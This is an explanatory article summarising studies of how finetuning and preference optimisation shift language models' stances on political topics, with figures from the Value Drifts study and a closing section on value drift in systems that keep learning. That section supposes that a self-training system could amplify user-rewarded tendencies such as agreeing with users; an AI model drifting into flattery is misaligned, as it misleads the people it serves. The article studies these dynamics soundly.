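After learning to predict text, a chat model usually goes through two more stages of training. In *supervised finetuning*, it learns to reproduce example answers. In *preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of answers where a person or another model has chosen one over the other.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights to see which stage has more influence on values. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. The drift in a given stance is then

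M = average probability after training − average probability before.

Supervised finetuning quickly moved the models' stances toward those most common in the training data. Training the 3-billion-weight Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

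A model's stance can change without its values changing. The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, so a model trained on them may have learned to avoid giving opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation then changes values very little. Their figures are partly consistent with this. The table shows the change in support after training with three common methods on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

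| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Supervised finetuning had the largest effects on the model's values. Most changes from preference optimisation were small, although SimPO, a preference optimisation method, had a slightly larger effect on immigration than finetuning on Alpaca did.

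The small effects come partly from the data. In the usual preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style and length, so training on them does little to change the model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting answer was always the preferred one, the small Llama's support for immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but did not change with PPO.

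PPO resists such changes because it trains the model to maximise roughly

reward − β · (distance from the finetuned model),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the answers the model gave after supervised finetuning. When the researchers lowered β, the model's stances moved further. DPO was also less effective when the preferred answers opposed immigration, because the finetuned model already leaned the other way. It moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Earlier training therefore gives a model's values some protection, but a developer can overcome much of it with the right data and method.

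### Values in systems that keep learning

In all of these experiments, researchers finished training the model before they tested it. A system that learned continually would keep changing while people used it, and its own conversations could become its training data. There is very little direct evidence about what would happen to its values.

The WildChat results are a rough guide to what a system might learn from its own conversations, because they show what a model learns from a large collection of ordinary ones. The Llama model picked up another chatbot's neutrality early in training, although nobody had chosen the conversations to teach it values. A system that trained on its own conversations would mostly see its existing stances repeated, which might keep them stable. But any tendency that users rewarded, such as agreeing with them, could grow with each round of training.

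A system that keeps learning from its work could also drift if that work is narrow. Graham and colleagues found political shifts after training GPT-4.1 on as few as 50 answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant. They also found that mixing in general data did not remove the effects of such narrow training. A system learning on the job in a human resources department might collect 50 such answers in a day.

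Some systems learn by saving notes and adding them to later prompts. Graham and colleagues tested something similar by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers as examples of its past responses. Its views on other subjects shifted in the same direction as after finetuning, but much less. Notes are also easier to inspect and delete than changes to the weights.

Learning about unrelated subjects could weaken values too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model to care about animals, and much of that concern disappeared after further training on 2,500 ordinary examples. A popular assistant has far more conversations than that every day. But their model was small and had acquired the concern in a single short round of training. Values that a developer reinforces throughout a large model's training may last much longer.
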